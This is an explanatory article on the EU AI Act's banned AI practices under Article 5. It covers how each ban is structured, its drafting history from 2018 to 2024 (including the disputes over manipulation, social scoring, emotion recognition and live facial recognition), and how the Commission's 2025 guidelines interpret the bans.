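# Prohibited practices in AI law: how the bans are written, interpreted and avoided

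## What Europe's AI Act bans and how a ban is built

Prohibited practices in AI law are ways of supplying or using artificial intelligence that a legislature has banned outright. Most AI regulation instead allows a company to sell a risky system if it tests the system, documents it and lets people oversee it. The fullest list of outright bans is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). The list had eight bans in 2024. An amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two more, which began to apply on 2 December 2026.

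The AI Act has four risk tiers, and the bans are the top one. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, describes the tiers in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a non-binding interpretation of Article 5. The top tier covers practices whose risk to fundamental rights and EU values is "unacceptable". The second covers high-risk systems, which companies and public bodies may supply and use if they meet strict duties. The third carries transparency duties, such as labelling deepfakes. All other systems pose minimal or no risk, and the Act does not regulate them apart from voluntary codes of conduct.

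A system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, or if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Lawmakers created a tier above this one because, according to recital 28 in the Act's preamble, some practices are so abusive that they contradict human dignity, freedom, equality, democracy and the rule of law.

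The amended Article 5(1) has ten points, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

| Point | What Article 5(1) bans | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | 2 February 2025 |
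| (b) | Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour, with the same kind of harm | 2 February 2025 |
| (ba) | Making realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent | 2 December 2026 |
| (bb) | Making child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| (c) | Social scoring that leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated setting, or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment | 2 February 2025 |
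| (d) | Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | 2 February 2025 |
| (e) | Building or expanding facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage | 2 February 2025 |
| (f) | Inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| (g) | Sorting individuals by biometric data to infer race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | 2 February 2025 |
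| (h) | Live remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, outside three listed purposes | 2 February 2025 |

The Commission counts nine bans on its own page, because it treats the two additions of 2026 as one.

### Whom the bans bind, and which acts they cover

Article 5 bans a list of acts, and in practice those who commit them are providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it or puts it into service under the provider's own name, for payment or free. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, for anything other than a personal, non-professional activity. Companies, public authorities and individuals can all be either. A city that builds a scoring tool and then runs it is both. When a police force runs a system, the deployer is the force, not the officer using it. The European Commission adds that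 the force remains the deployer even if it hires contractors to operate the software.

The Act applies to a provider based outside the EU once it supplies a system in the EU. It also applies to a provider or deployer outside the EU if people use the system's output inside the EU. Within the EU, old treaty opt-outs in police and justice matters leave two gaps. Ireland may decide not to apply the rules on live biometric identification by police, and Denmark may decide not to fully apply the bans on police use of live identification, biometric sorting and crime prediction.

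Most of the bans cover three acts: placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service and using it. Placing on the market means making a system available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. This applies whether customers download the system, reach it through the cloud or a programming interface, or buy it inside a physical product. Putting into service means supplying a system for first use directly to a deployer, or starting to use one's own, for its intended purpose. The Commission gives the example of a public authority that develops a tool in-house to predict which recipients of household allowances will commit fraud, and then deploys it.

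The Act does not define "use", the third activity covered by the bans. The Commission interprets it broadly to include using a system at any time after it reaches the market or enters service, and any misuse, foreseeable or not. So an employer that uses a product to infer its staff's emotions breaches point (f) even if the provider's contract forbade it.

The ban on putting a system into service includes the words "for this specific purpose" in points (d) to (g) but not in points (a) to (c), a small difference that matters for systems with many uses, such as chatbots. Both groups of bans apply to general-purpose systems, but the Commission expects different things of their providers. It expects a chatbot's provider to build in technical safeguards against manipulation under point (a) before release. The provider of a system that can recognise emotions may have no way of knowing whether a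 customer will use that function in an office or somewhere lawful, so the Commission mainly expects the provider to exclude the banned use in its terms, instruct customers accordingly, and act if it learns of misuse.

Point (h), on live facial recognition and similar techniques, covers only use. A company can build a system that identifies passers-by in real time and sell it to a police force without breaching Article 5, though it is still the provider of a high-risk system. The breach occurs when the force, or someone acting for it, uses the system in a public place for law enforcement outside the three permitted purposes. Because the ban is limited to law enforcement, a shop or stadium that does the same thing for its own ends falls outside point (h). It is instead subject to the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which restricts the processing of biometric data.

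### Taking one ban apart

The ban on emotion recognition is short and contains most of the parts used to build the other bans. Suppose an employer runs software on video of staff meetings to find out which employees are angry or anxious. The act is using the system, the function is inferring a person's emotions, and the context is the workplace. Point (f) also has an exception for systems intended for medical or safety reasons, but this employer has no such reason. The practice is unlawful because it meets every condition and no exception applies.

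Change any one of these and Article 5 no longer applies:

- A laboratory develops the same software and has not yet supplied it to anyone. The Act does not cover research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, although trials in real-world conditions are a different matter.
- The employer's software only transcribes what people say in meetings. It infers no emotions, so the function is missing.
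- A shop runs the emotion software on the faces of its customers. The function is there, but the people whose emotions it reads are neither at work nor in education.
- The employer installs the software for a genuine safety reason, and the exception applies.

In the last two cases, the system is lawful under Article 5 but counts as high-risk because Annex III lists emotion recognition. The transcription tool may well carry no heavy duties.

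Point (f) does not require proof of harm, such as a lost promotion or distress to an employee, because lawmakers treated the practice as wrong in itself in those two settings. Points (a) and (b) apply in any setting but set a demanding test of harm. Under point (a), an authority would have to show that a technique was subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. It would also have to show that the technique aimed at, or resulted in, appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, that they made a decision they otherwise would not have made, and that significant harm followed or was reasonably likely. An app that tricks its users into a trivial purchase may meet every condition except significant harm, in which case the ban would not apply, though consumer law might.

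The ban on social scoring, in point (c), applies only if the scoring leads to unfavourable treatment. That treatment must either occur in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from or be unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. In other bans, a single word narrows the scope, such as "solely" in the ban on crime prediction or "untargeted" in the ban on scraping faces. Unlike the eight older bans, the two from 2026 depend, for providers, on what the system is intended for or on whether it has adequate safeguards.

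Article 5 covers only AI systems, so other software cannot breach it, whatever its effect on people. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

### What lies just outside a ban

According to the European Commission, most systems that qualify for an exception to a ban will be high-risk. Credit scoring resembles the banned practice of social scoring in that it evaluates people, and it is high-risk when it does not meet the conditions of the ban in point (c). The same goes for software that assesses people for health and life insurance.

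A high-risk system that is ordinarily lawful can also become a prohibited one. For example, a system that decides who is entitled to social security benefits may meet all the conditions of the social scoring ban in Article 5(1)(c) if it marks claimants down for conduct unrelated to their claim. Supplying or using it is then forbidden. The Commission hopes that the duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, data governance and human oversight, will help keep lawful systems from becoming prohibited. That seems reasonable, but meeting those duties is no defence to a breach of Article 5.

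The bans still apply to a system that its provider has shown is not high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a provider may conclude that a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, for instance if it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that conclusion and register the system.

Article 5(8) leaves intact every prohibition elsewhere in EU law, so a practice that Article 5 does not ban can still be illegal. An employer who uses AI to read workers' emotions for safety reasons needs a legal basis under data protection law and must respect national rules on working conditions, which member states may make stricter than the Act. A trader who scores customers may be committing an unfair commercial practice. The Commission adds that the exceptions in Article 5 do not justify breaking an obligation found elsewhere.

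### Who decides what the words mean

Many of the terms above ("significant harm", "unrelated", "use") are open to argument, and the texts that explain them do not carry equal weight. The articles of the Act are the law. The recitals give the legislature's reasons. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent information site, recitals are not binding by themselves, but courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles. The Commission's guidelines carry less weight than the recitals. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

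The term "use" shows how the layers fit together. The articles do not define it, and the Commission, citing recital 28, concluded that it includes unforeseeable misuse. That reading is plausible, and companies would be unwise to ignore it, but the Court could reject it.

In practice the guidelines have more influence than their status suggests. In *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices*, the law firm Paul, Weiss expected authorities and courts to find them persuasive. The Act now also requires member states to take the Commission's guidelines into account when they lay down and implement penalties. But the examples in the guidelines are only indicative. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, also says in *Prohibited practices* that applying Article 5 takes a case-by-case assessment.

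The guidelines of February 2025 do not cover the two newer bans, points (ba) and (bb), as Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, points out. On the day those bans took effect, the Commission had only draft guidance on them, with a consultation open until 8 January 2027, according to the Swedish technology news site Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). For now, anyone interpreting the two bans has to rely on the articles, the recitals of the amending law, and a draft that may change.

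### When the rules began to apply

The Act took effect in stages. The dates come from Article 113, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces in consolidated form, and from the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Date | What happened or happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force; no ban applies yet |
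| 2 February 2025 | The eight original bans begin to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | The rules on penalties begin to apply, with the Act's highest fines for breaches of Article 5 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general date of application, which brings in the remaining enforcement rules |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans begin to apply |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk systems listed in Annex III |
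| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk systems in regulated products |

For their first six months, the original bans carried no penalty under the Act, and the general enforcement rules took another year to apply. Both were already in place when the new bans took effect. The European Commission published a notice that day, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

The last two dates in the table are later than lawmakers first planned. The duties for systems in Annex III were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The shop that reads its customers' emotions is outside Article 5, and the high-risk duties will not apply to it until December 2027. Until then, the main legal limits on it come from other laws, chiefly data protection law. If the shop's system is on the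 market before December 2027, the duties will apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Older systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The bans in Article 5 apply to older and new systems alike.

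## How the list was written, 2018 to 2024

The eight original bans took more than five years to write. The Commission proposed four of them in April 2021, and the European Parliament added the other four in June 2023. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, added none but rewrote parts of the Commission's four. Parliament and the Council both had to approve the AI Act, so the final list is a compromise between their versions.

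### The dispute over "red lines"

In 2018 the Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose 52 members were to write ethics guidelines and then policy recommendations. Two members had the job of naming what Europe should never do with AI: Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that, after several workshops, the pair's list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring of the kind found in China, automated identification of people by their faces, and covert AI systems.

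A leaked early draft of the guidelines had a section on "red lines", uses that should not happen on EU territory, according to the law firm Freshfields in *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*. When the group published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines* on 18 December 2018, the heading had become "Critical concerns raised by AI", and the group admitted in that section that members had not agreed on how far the listed uses were a concern. The published draft was also inconsistent about scoring. A passage on citizens' rights ruled out systematic scoring by governments, but the section on concerns accepted scoring in a limited field, such as schools or driving licences, if the procedure was transparent and, ideally, people could opt out.

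The final guidelines of 8 April 2019 did not use the terms "red lines" or "non-negotiable". Instead, the group wrote about tensions between principles and trade-offs that developers should weigh and document. Metzinger (2019) had already objected to this approach in slides for a European Parliament panel that March, arguing that in some situations there is no ethically acceptable trade-off.

Members who lost the argument blamed industry. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby group DIGITALEUROPE, had made sure the term disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment, so this account comes from one side only. According to Metzinger's slides, the group had 23 company representatives, 19 academics and 10 people from civil society. Klöver and Fanta also include lobbying associations, which brings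 the industry total to 26, exactly half the group. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) puts industry's share at two-thirds, which looks too high. Some of the pressure to cut text came from academics. Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to leave unless the group removed a passage on the long-term risks of very capable AI.

In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), Bonefeld-Dahl called the guidelines a breakthrough and looked forward to "agile" trials of policy. Metzinger called the process "ethics washing", by which he meant holding ethical debates to delay or replace regulation. In an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he wrote that the guidelines were still the best in the world, though a compromise he was not proud of. The digital rights group Access Now urged the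 Commission to set the red lines itself.

One of them returned within three months, when the group's second report, in June 2019, recommended a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals. ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* lists this ban first among its selected highlights. The report also called for criteria for defining red lines. Access Now applauded both points in *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, but complained that the report's overriding aim was to spread AI as fast as possible.

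### From the White Paper to four bans

The Commission's White Paper of 19 February 2020, a consultation document on future AI law, proposed duties for high-risk systems but no list of bans. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius recall that a leaked version had included a moratorium on facial recognition, but the Commission removed it before publication and promised a public debate instead. Two ethicists from the expert group complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had not listened to its own experts.

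Fourteen months later, on 21 April 2021, the Commission proposed a draft that banned subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by police. According to GRC World Forums, it had by then abandoned the broader idea of banning indiscriminate surveillance. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU to ban unacceptable 'subliminal' AI systems* (2021) reported that Margrethe Vestager, the Commission vice-president who presented the draft, described the scoring ban as covering any system that ranks people by their social behaviour. The draft itself was narrower and left private companies free to score people.

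The table follows each ban through the four main versions.

| Practice | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Ban on subliminal techniques | Same techniques, but no need to prove intent to distort behaviour | Adds manipulative and deceptive techniques | Close to Parliament's version |
| Exploiting vulnerability | Ban covering age and disability | Adds social or economic situation | Adds personality traits too | Council's list |
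| Social scoring | Ban for public authorities | Ban for everyone | Ban for everyone | Ban for everyone |
| Live biometric identification in public places | Ban for police, with exceptions | Ban for police, with wider exceptions | Ban for everyone, no exceptions | Ban for police, with exceptions and stricter conditions |
| Emotion recognition | No ban | No ban | Ban in policing, border control, work and education | Ban in work and education |
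| Crime prediction about individuals | No ban | No ban | Ban on predictions from profiling, traits, location or past crimes | Ban on predictions "solely" from profiling or traits |
| Untargeted scraping of faces | No ban | No ban | Ban | Ban |
| Biometric sorting | No ban | No ban | Ban covering sensitive or protected characteristics | Ban covering a closed list of characteristics |

### Manipulation: from intent to effect

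The Commission's first ban covered "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" deployed "in order to" distort someone's behaviour, if this caused or was likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Almost every part of this wording drew objections. Uuk (2022) gathered many of them in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of AI.

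BEUC wanted lawmakers to delete "in order to". It argued that the phrase would require authorities to prove intent, even though an AI system can manipulate people without anyone intending it. BEUC also wanted the ban to cover economic and societal harm. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, pointed out that many systems target groups rather than individuals. EDRi and Amnesty International also objected that the list of vulnerabilities, which covered only age and disability, was too short. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American privacy group, called "subliminal" vague and proposed that the ban cover any manipulation technique. Google and Facebook also complained about the vagueness, but they and industry's critics did not agree on how to fix it.

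The word "subliminal" would have covered little, as Uuk's own example shows. Suppose an AI system uses sensors to detect when a person last filled a water bottle, and shows them a Coca-Cola advertisement just as they get thirsty. The person may not know why the advertisement appeared, but it is not subliminal because they can see it. Uuk uses the term only for stimuli lasting less than about 50 milliseconds.

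Grady (2022), writing for the think tank Center for Data Innovation in *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic*, argued that there should be no ban. Grady considered the fear of AI mind control unfounded and existing law sufficient, and expected the ban to hold back legitimate products. Others doubted that the ban would have much effect. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, saw only a small chance that it would affect the design of recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on a platform.

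The governments accepted BEUC's point about intent. Their position, adopted on 6 December 2022 and set out in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), replaced "in order to" with "with the objective to or the effect of". The preamble added that the ban could apply even if nobody intended the harm. But the Council kept "subliminal" and the restriction to physical or psychological harm. It said the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling, already protected consumers from economic harm. It also reassured businesses in the preamble that common and legitimate commercial practices would not in themselves count as manipulation.

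Parliament changed the two points the Council had left alone. It added "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to the ban on subliminal ones, and it replaced physical or psychological harm with "significant harm". It also borrowed the consumer directive's test of whether a person's decision-making is appreciably impaired. The unofficial copy of the agreed text in Algolia's *Article 5* shows that most of these changes survived the negotiations.

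| Element of the manipulation ban | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
| Link to the distorted behaviour | "In order to" | Objective or effect | Objective or effect |
| Impaired decision | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Necessary |
| Kind of harm | Physical or psychological | Physical or psychological | Any kind, if significant |
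| Who suffers it | The person or another person | The person or another person | The person, another person or a group |
| Likelihood of harm | Likely | Reasonably likely | Reasonably likely |

The move to "significant harm" widened the ban in one respect and narrowed it in another. Financial loss now counts, as BEUC had asked, but minor psychological harm that would have met the Commission's wording no longer does. Uuk's request for a separate category of societal harm, such as damage to elections or the rule of law, failed. The soft drink advertisement probably remains lawful, because one unwanted drink is unlikely to count as significant harm.

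The companion ban on exploiting vulnerabilities went through fewer changes. In November 2021 the Council, then under Slovenia's presidency, added people who are vulnerable because of their social or economic situation. Parliament also wanted to add known or predicted personality traits, which would have brought the ban much closer to covering personalised advertising. The final text uses the Council's shorter list and Parliament's wording, "significant harm".

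### The academic criticism of the 2021 draft

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the Commission's two clauses did not match the ordinary meaning of manipulation. In the definition they use, a manipulator intentionally and covertly exploits a person's vulnerability to use that person's decision-making for the manipulator's own ends. The draft included versions of intent, covertness and vulnerability, but it required harm to the victim instead of gain to the manipulator. A company could therefore manipulate people for profit as long as no individual was likely to suffer physical or psychological harm.

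The Commission had illustrated the clauses with an inaudible sound that keeps truck drivers at the wheel for longer than is safe, and with a talking doll that leads a child into dangerous games. The two scholars thought these examples "border on the fantastical". They were more worried about ordinary cases that would escape:

- Harm can build up slowly, for instance through a feed designed to keep children watching, without any single event serious enough to prove.
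- Harm can come from how users behave together, as with discriminatory ratings on a dating app, and the draft's preamble treated factors outside the provider's control as a reason not to presume intent.
- One company can classify people, say by their emotions, while another uses the classification to exploit them.
- A vendor can sell a configurable, general-purpose system and deny any manipulative purpose, much as sellers of stalkerware market it as a way to track children.

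They also said that the clauses added little to the consumer directive. They pointed to Canada's privacy law as an alternative to a harm test. That law allows companies to use personal data only for purposes a reasonable person would consider appropriate.

The final text addressed several of these points. The ban no longer requires intent to distort behaviour, so the vendor's denial is less useful, although the word "purposefully" restores an element of purpose for techniques that are not subliminal. The ban also covers harm to groups. The preamble includes harm that accumulates over time, using wording from the Council's 2022 version, and limits the exemption for outside factors to those that a provider or deployer could not reasonably foresee and mitigate.

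The central objection still applies. The ban depends on harm to the victim, the threshold for that harm is now higher, and the manipulator's gain is irrelevant. Lawmakers did not adopt a reasonable-person test or write a rule for cases where one company classifies people and another exploits them.

### Social scoring: from public authorities to everyone

The Commission's draft barred a city from ranking residents by their "trustworthiness" and then penalising them in an unrelated setting, but it let a company do so. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found the reason for this distinction unclear. They argued that private firms run deliveries, telecommunications and transport, and that losing access to such services can hurt a person as badly as losing a state service. They also asked what would happen if a public body used a ranking of freelancers that LinkedIn offered to everyone. The EU's data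 protection authorities had called in June 2021 for a ban on all social scoring.

The governments agreed quickly. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a progress report dated 22 November 2021, records that Slovenia's draft extended the ban to private actors. It gives no reason beyond saying that the ban should not stop at the public sector. Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, included the same extension in the amendments they circulated in February 2023, according to European Business Review. Because both institutions wanted the extension, neither had to make concessions to get it.

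Some details did change in favour of business. The Council's preamble protected lawful evaluations of people for a specific purpose, and its version placed AI for life and health insurance in the high-risk tier, so insurers could go on assessing customers, subject to duties. The Council also removed the undefined word "trustworthiness". Other phrases that had troubled the two scholars are still in the law. They doubted that anyone could say where one "context" ends and another begins, for example whether credit card records and welfare payments belong together because both concern money. They also expected vendors and authorities to blame each other over whether a score was "leading to" the bad treatment.

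### Emotion recognition and crime prediction

The Commission's draft required only that users of most emotion recognition systems tell people the systems were in use. It classed systems that detect emotions for police or border authorities as high-risk. The data protection authorities wanted a general ban with narrow exceptions, such as some health uses, and Access Now and EDRi also campaigned for prohibition. The Council only stressed the duty to inform.

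Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 banned emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and education. Parliament argued that the science was weak, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that unreliable readings could lead to discrimination. The ban would not have covered a shop reading its customers' faces, although Wörsdörfer (2023), in *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes it as complete. The final text keeps the ban in workplaces and education, where employers and schools hold power over the people they observe, but drops it for policing and border control. It also adds the exception for medical and safety reasons. In return for the settings it lost, Parliament got emotion recognition outside the ban classed as high-risk in general, where the Commission had mostly required a notice.

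Parliament and the governments initially took opposing positions on crime prediction. The Commission had classed police tools that predict offending as high-risk. The Council then removed "crime analytics", which searches large data sets for patterns about people, from the high-risk list. Meanwhile, the criminal justice organisation Fair Trials, EDRi and some forty other groups called for a ban in March 2022. They argued that such systems undermine the presumption of innocence and repeat the bias in past policing. Benifei and Tudorache included a ban in their draft report the following month.

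Parliament's version of the ban on predictive policing covered predictions about individuals and groups, administrative as well as criminal offences, and predictions that drew on a person's location or past criminal behaviour. The final ban covers only the risk that an individual will commit a criminal offence, and only if the assessment rests "solely" on profiling or on personality traits. It also exempts tools that support a human assessment already grounded in objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The word "solely" was in none of the three institutions' earlier versions of the ban. Its addition accounts for most of the narrowing, because a system that adds other relevant evidence to a profile may fall outside the ban. The Council accurately described the result as a ban on "some cases of predictive policing for individuals" when it announced the deal.

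Parliament's other two additions reached the final text with fewer cuts. The ban on untargeted scraping of facial images passed almost unchanged. The ban on biometric sorting had covered sensitive or protected characteristics in general. It now covers only those listed in point (g), and exceptions were added for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data and for some police work.

### Live facial recognition and the December 2023 deal

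The dispute over live biometric identification did the most to shape the final agreement. Interior and justice ministers discussed the draft in July 2021, and police use was a main subject at a workshop officials held that September. Two months later, Slovenia's compromise text lengthened the list of permitted purposes. The Council of the EU called this a slight extension in that document, but simply an extension in the progress report. The compromise text also let others operate such systems on behalf of the police and expressly excluded national security from the Act.

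By December 2022 the Council's exceptions to the ban on live identification in public places covered searches for potential victims of crime and for suspects in a range of offences punishable by at least three years in prison, as well as terrorist attacks and threats to critical infrastructure, life, health or safety. The Council also dropped the Commission's requirement that a threat be "imminent". But Parliament voted in June 2023 to ban live identification in public places for everyone, without exceptions. The centre-right European People's Party tried to restore some exceptions but failed in the plenary vote. Parliament also wanted to restrict identification from recorded footage to serious crimes, with a judge's approval.

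Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. The talks were closed and no official record links one concession to another, so any account of who traded what is partly inference. Still, the pattern in the texts is fairly clear. The governments kept police use of live identification. Parliament kept its four new bans, but dropped police and border settings from the ban on emotion recognition and accepted the word "solely" in the ban on crime prediction.

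Parliament also won conditions on the police exceptions. The exception for finding suspects was cut from 32 listed offences to 16, and each must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three. In addition to getting authorisation from a court or independent authority, police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system. Identification from recorded footage, which the Commission's draft had already classed as high-risk, gained a separate authorisation requirement.

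Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council adopted it on 21 May.

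## How the Commission's guidelines interpret the bans

The AI Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on applying Article 5. The Commission approved them on 4 February 2025, two days after the eight original bans began to apply. The guidelines are about 135 pages long. For each ban, they explain the reasons for it and the meaning of its terms, give examples, and describe similar practices that remain lawful.

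The guidelines are not binding, but a company that ignores them may have to defend its system before the Commission, which wrote them. National market surveillance authorities enforce the bans. If a case has effects in other countries, the authority must inform the Commission and its counterparts there, and the Commission decides under the Act's "Union safeguard procedure" whether the system is a prohibited practice. In purely domestic cases, the Commission wants authorities to draw on the guidelines so that similar cases have similar outcomes.

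### Publication and timing

The text approved in February was a draft. The covering note, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025), gave two reasons for approving it before formal adoption. Translation into all EU languages would take time, and the bans were about to apply. The bans already applied by the date on the note. The guidelines would become "applicable" only when the Commission formally adopted them, once every translation was ready.

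That took almost six months. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, all language versions have been available since 29 July 2025. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a University of Trento summary, dates the formal adoption to the same month.

The guidelines seem to have changed little on adoption. The BioDiritto summary matches the February text on the main rules of interpretation, general-purpose systems and enforcement, and mentions no amendments. The European Commission's page *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) still carries the date 4 February and offers both the February approval and the translated guidelines for download.

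The main complaint about the guidelines' timing is that companies had to obey the bans before they could read the Commission's explanation of them. In Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines*, Toby Bond and Kate Deniston of the law firm Bird & Bird called the guidelines "long-awaited" and later than expected. The Commission had consulted companies, civil society and others only in late 2024. In its covering note, the Commission explains why it published a draft instead of waiting for translations, but not why the draft missed the deadline.

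The delay probably did limited damage, because nobody could be fined under the Act before August 2025. Paul, Weiss presented the guidelines as providing clarity before the penalties began. But the guidelines came too late to help a company that had to decide by 2 February whether to withdraw a product. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also attributes some of the legal uncertainty to the Act's timetable, which gave member states until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce bans that already applied.

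### Every condition, and each case on its facts

A practice breaches Article 5 only if it meets every condition of a ban, so an authority has to establish all of them. Summaries of the conditions are not always reliable. For example, the Bundesnetzagentur's English page repeats the conditions of the manipulation ban under the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. This appears to be a mistake, because the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities does not require a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique.

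The other general rule, in paragraph 7, is that authorities must assess each case on its own facts, so the examples are only indicative. A product's resemblance to an example is not enough for a company to treat the product as lawful or for an authority to find a breach.

This case-by-case approach fits poorly with the purpose of the guidelines. A Commission official told reporters that the ambition was "to provide legal certainty" for companies and authorities, according to BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*. heise online's *AI Act in practice* had described the need for guidance, since the Act's undefined terms made it hard to tell which practices were banned and which were merely high-risk. The guidelines settle many such questions, but a case-by-case rule is bound to leave some open. Bond and Deniston still saw "many grey areas" and advised providers to document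 their reasoning in borderline cases so they could later show it to a regulator.

### The narrow reading and the case against it

In paragraph 57, the European Commission also says that the scope of the bans "should be interpreted narrowly", which favours companies. Its reasons are that violations of Article 5 "interfere the most with the freedoms of others" and carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Bond and Deniston thought the rule might give businesses "a degree of comfort".

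The size of the fines is the better reason for reading the bans narrowly. A company that risks such a large penalty should be able to tell in advance what the law forbids, and it seems unfair to resolve a real doubt about the wording against the company. People are still protected under a narrow reading, since most systems that qualify for an exception to a ban are high-risk and other laws still apply.

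The Commission's reason about freedom is odd, because if violations interfere so gravely with other people's freedoms, that is an argument for reading the bans broadly. Perhaps the Commission meant that the bans restrict companies' freedom, but it did not write that.

The opposing argument relies on the purpose of the Act. EU courts generally interpret a provision in light of its wording, its context and the aims of the legislation, and one aim of the AI Act is a high level of protection for fundamental rights. The Commission accepts part of this argument and, in paragraph 51, tells readers to interpret the Act in light of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights. On this view, doubts should be resolved in favour of the person the ban protects, such as a worker whose employer analyses their facial expressions. The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet protect most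 people whom the bans miss, because for most of those systems they do not begin until December 2027.

Few commentators have criticised paragraph 57 directly, but several describe an approach that is hard to reconcile with it. Pingen (2025), in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, reports that the Commission wants the exclusions from the Act read narrowly, so that they do not undermine its protective aims, and that it stresses the precautionary principle, which favours acting against a serious risk before the proof is complete. Both point towards wider bans. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 24* calls the Commission's interpretation of the banned practices "notably broad".

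The ban on emotion recognition is a good example because the Commission had to interpret almost every word of it. The table draws on the guidelines and on accounts of them by the Bundesnetzagentur and Conventus Law.

| Term | How the Commission reads it | Effect on the ban |
|---|---|---|
| "Use" | Includes misuse that nobody could reasonably have foreseen | Wider |
| "Infer" | Includes identifying an emotion by matching a face or voice to a programmed pattern | Wider |
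| "Emotions" | A wide concept, though it leaves out physical states such as fatigue | Mostly wider |
| "Workplace" | Any setting where people work, including shops, cars and temporary sites | Wider |
| "Medical reasons" | Does not include checking staff's well-being, motivation or job satisfaction | Wider |
| "AI systems to infer emotions" | Only systems that work from biometric data, such as a face or voice | Narrower |

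Only the last reading clearly narrows the ban. The ban itself does not mention biometric data, so without this reading it would cover software that guesses employees' moods from the wording of their emails. In most of the other rows, the Commission chose the reading that protects more people. The Bundesnetzagentur tells readers not to interpret "emotions" narrowly, which is close to the opposite of paragraph 57.

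The narrow reading therefore seems more useful for deciding close cases than for describing how the Commission reads Article 5, and a company that relies on it is taking a risk. The problem of high fines also has a milder remedy, because the Act lists criteria that authorities must consider when they set a penalty. An authority could interpret a ban according to its purpose and still impose a lighter penalty on a company that had misjudged an unclear term.

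### What providers and deployers each have to do

The European Commission's guidelines divide responsibility between those who supply a system and those who use it, mainly in paragraphs 39 to 41. Article 5 itself does not. Under the guidelines, each operator should take the measures it is best placed to take, given its role and its control over the system.

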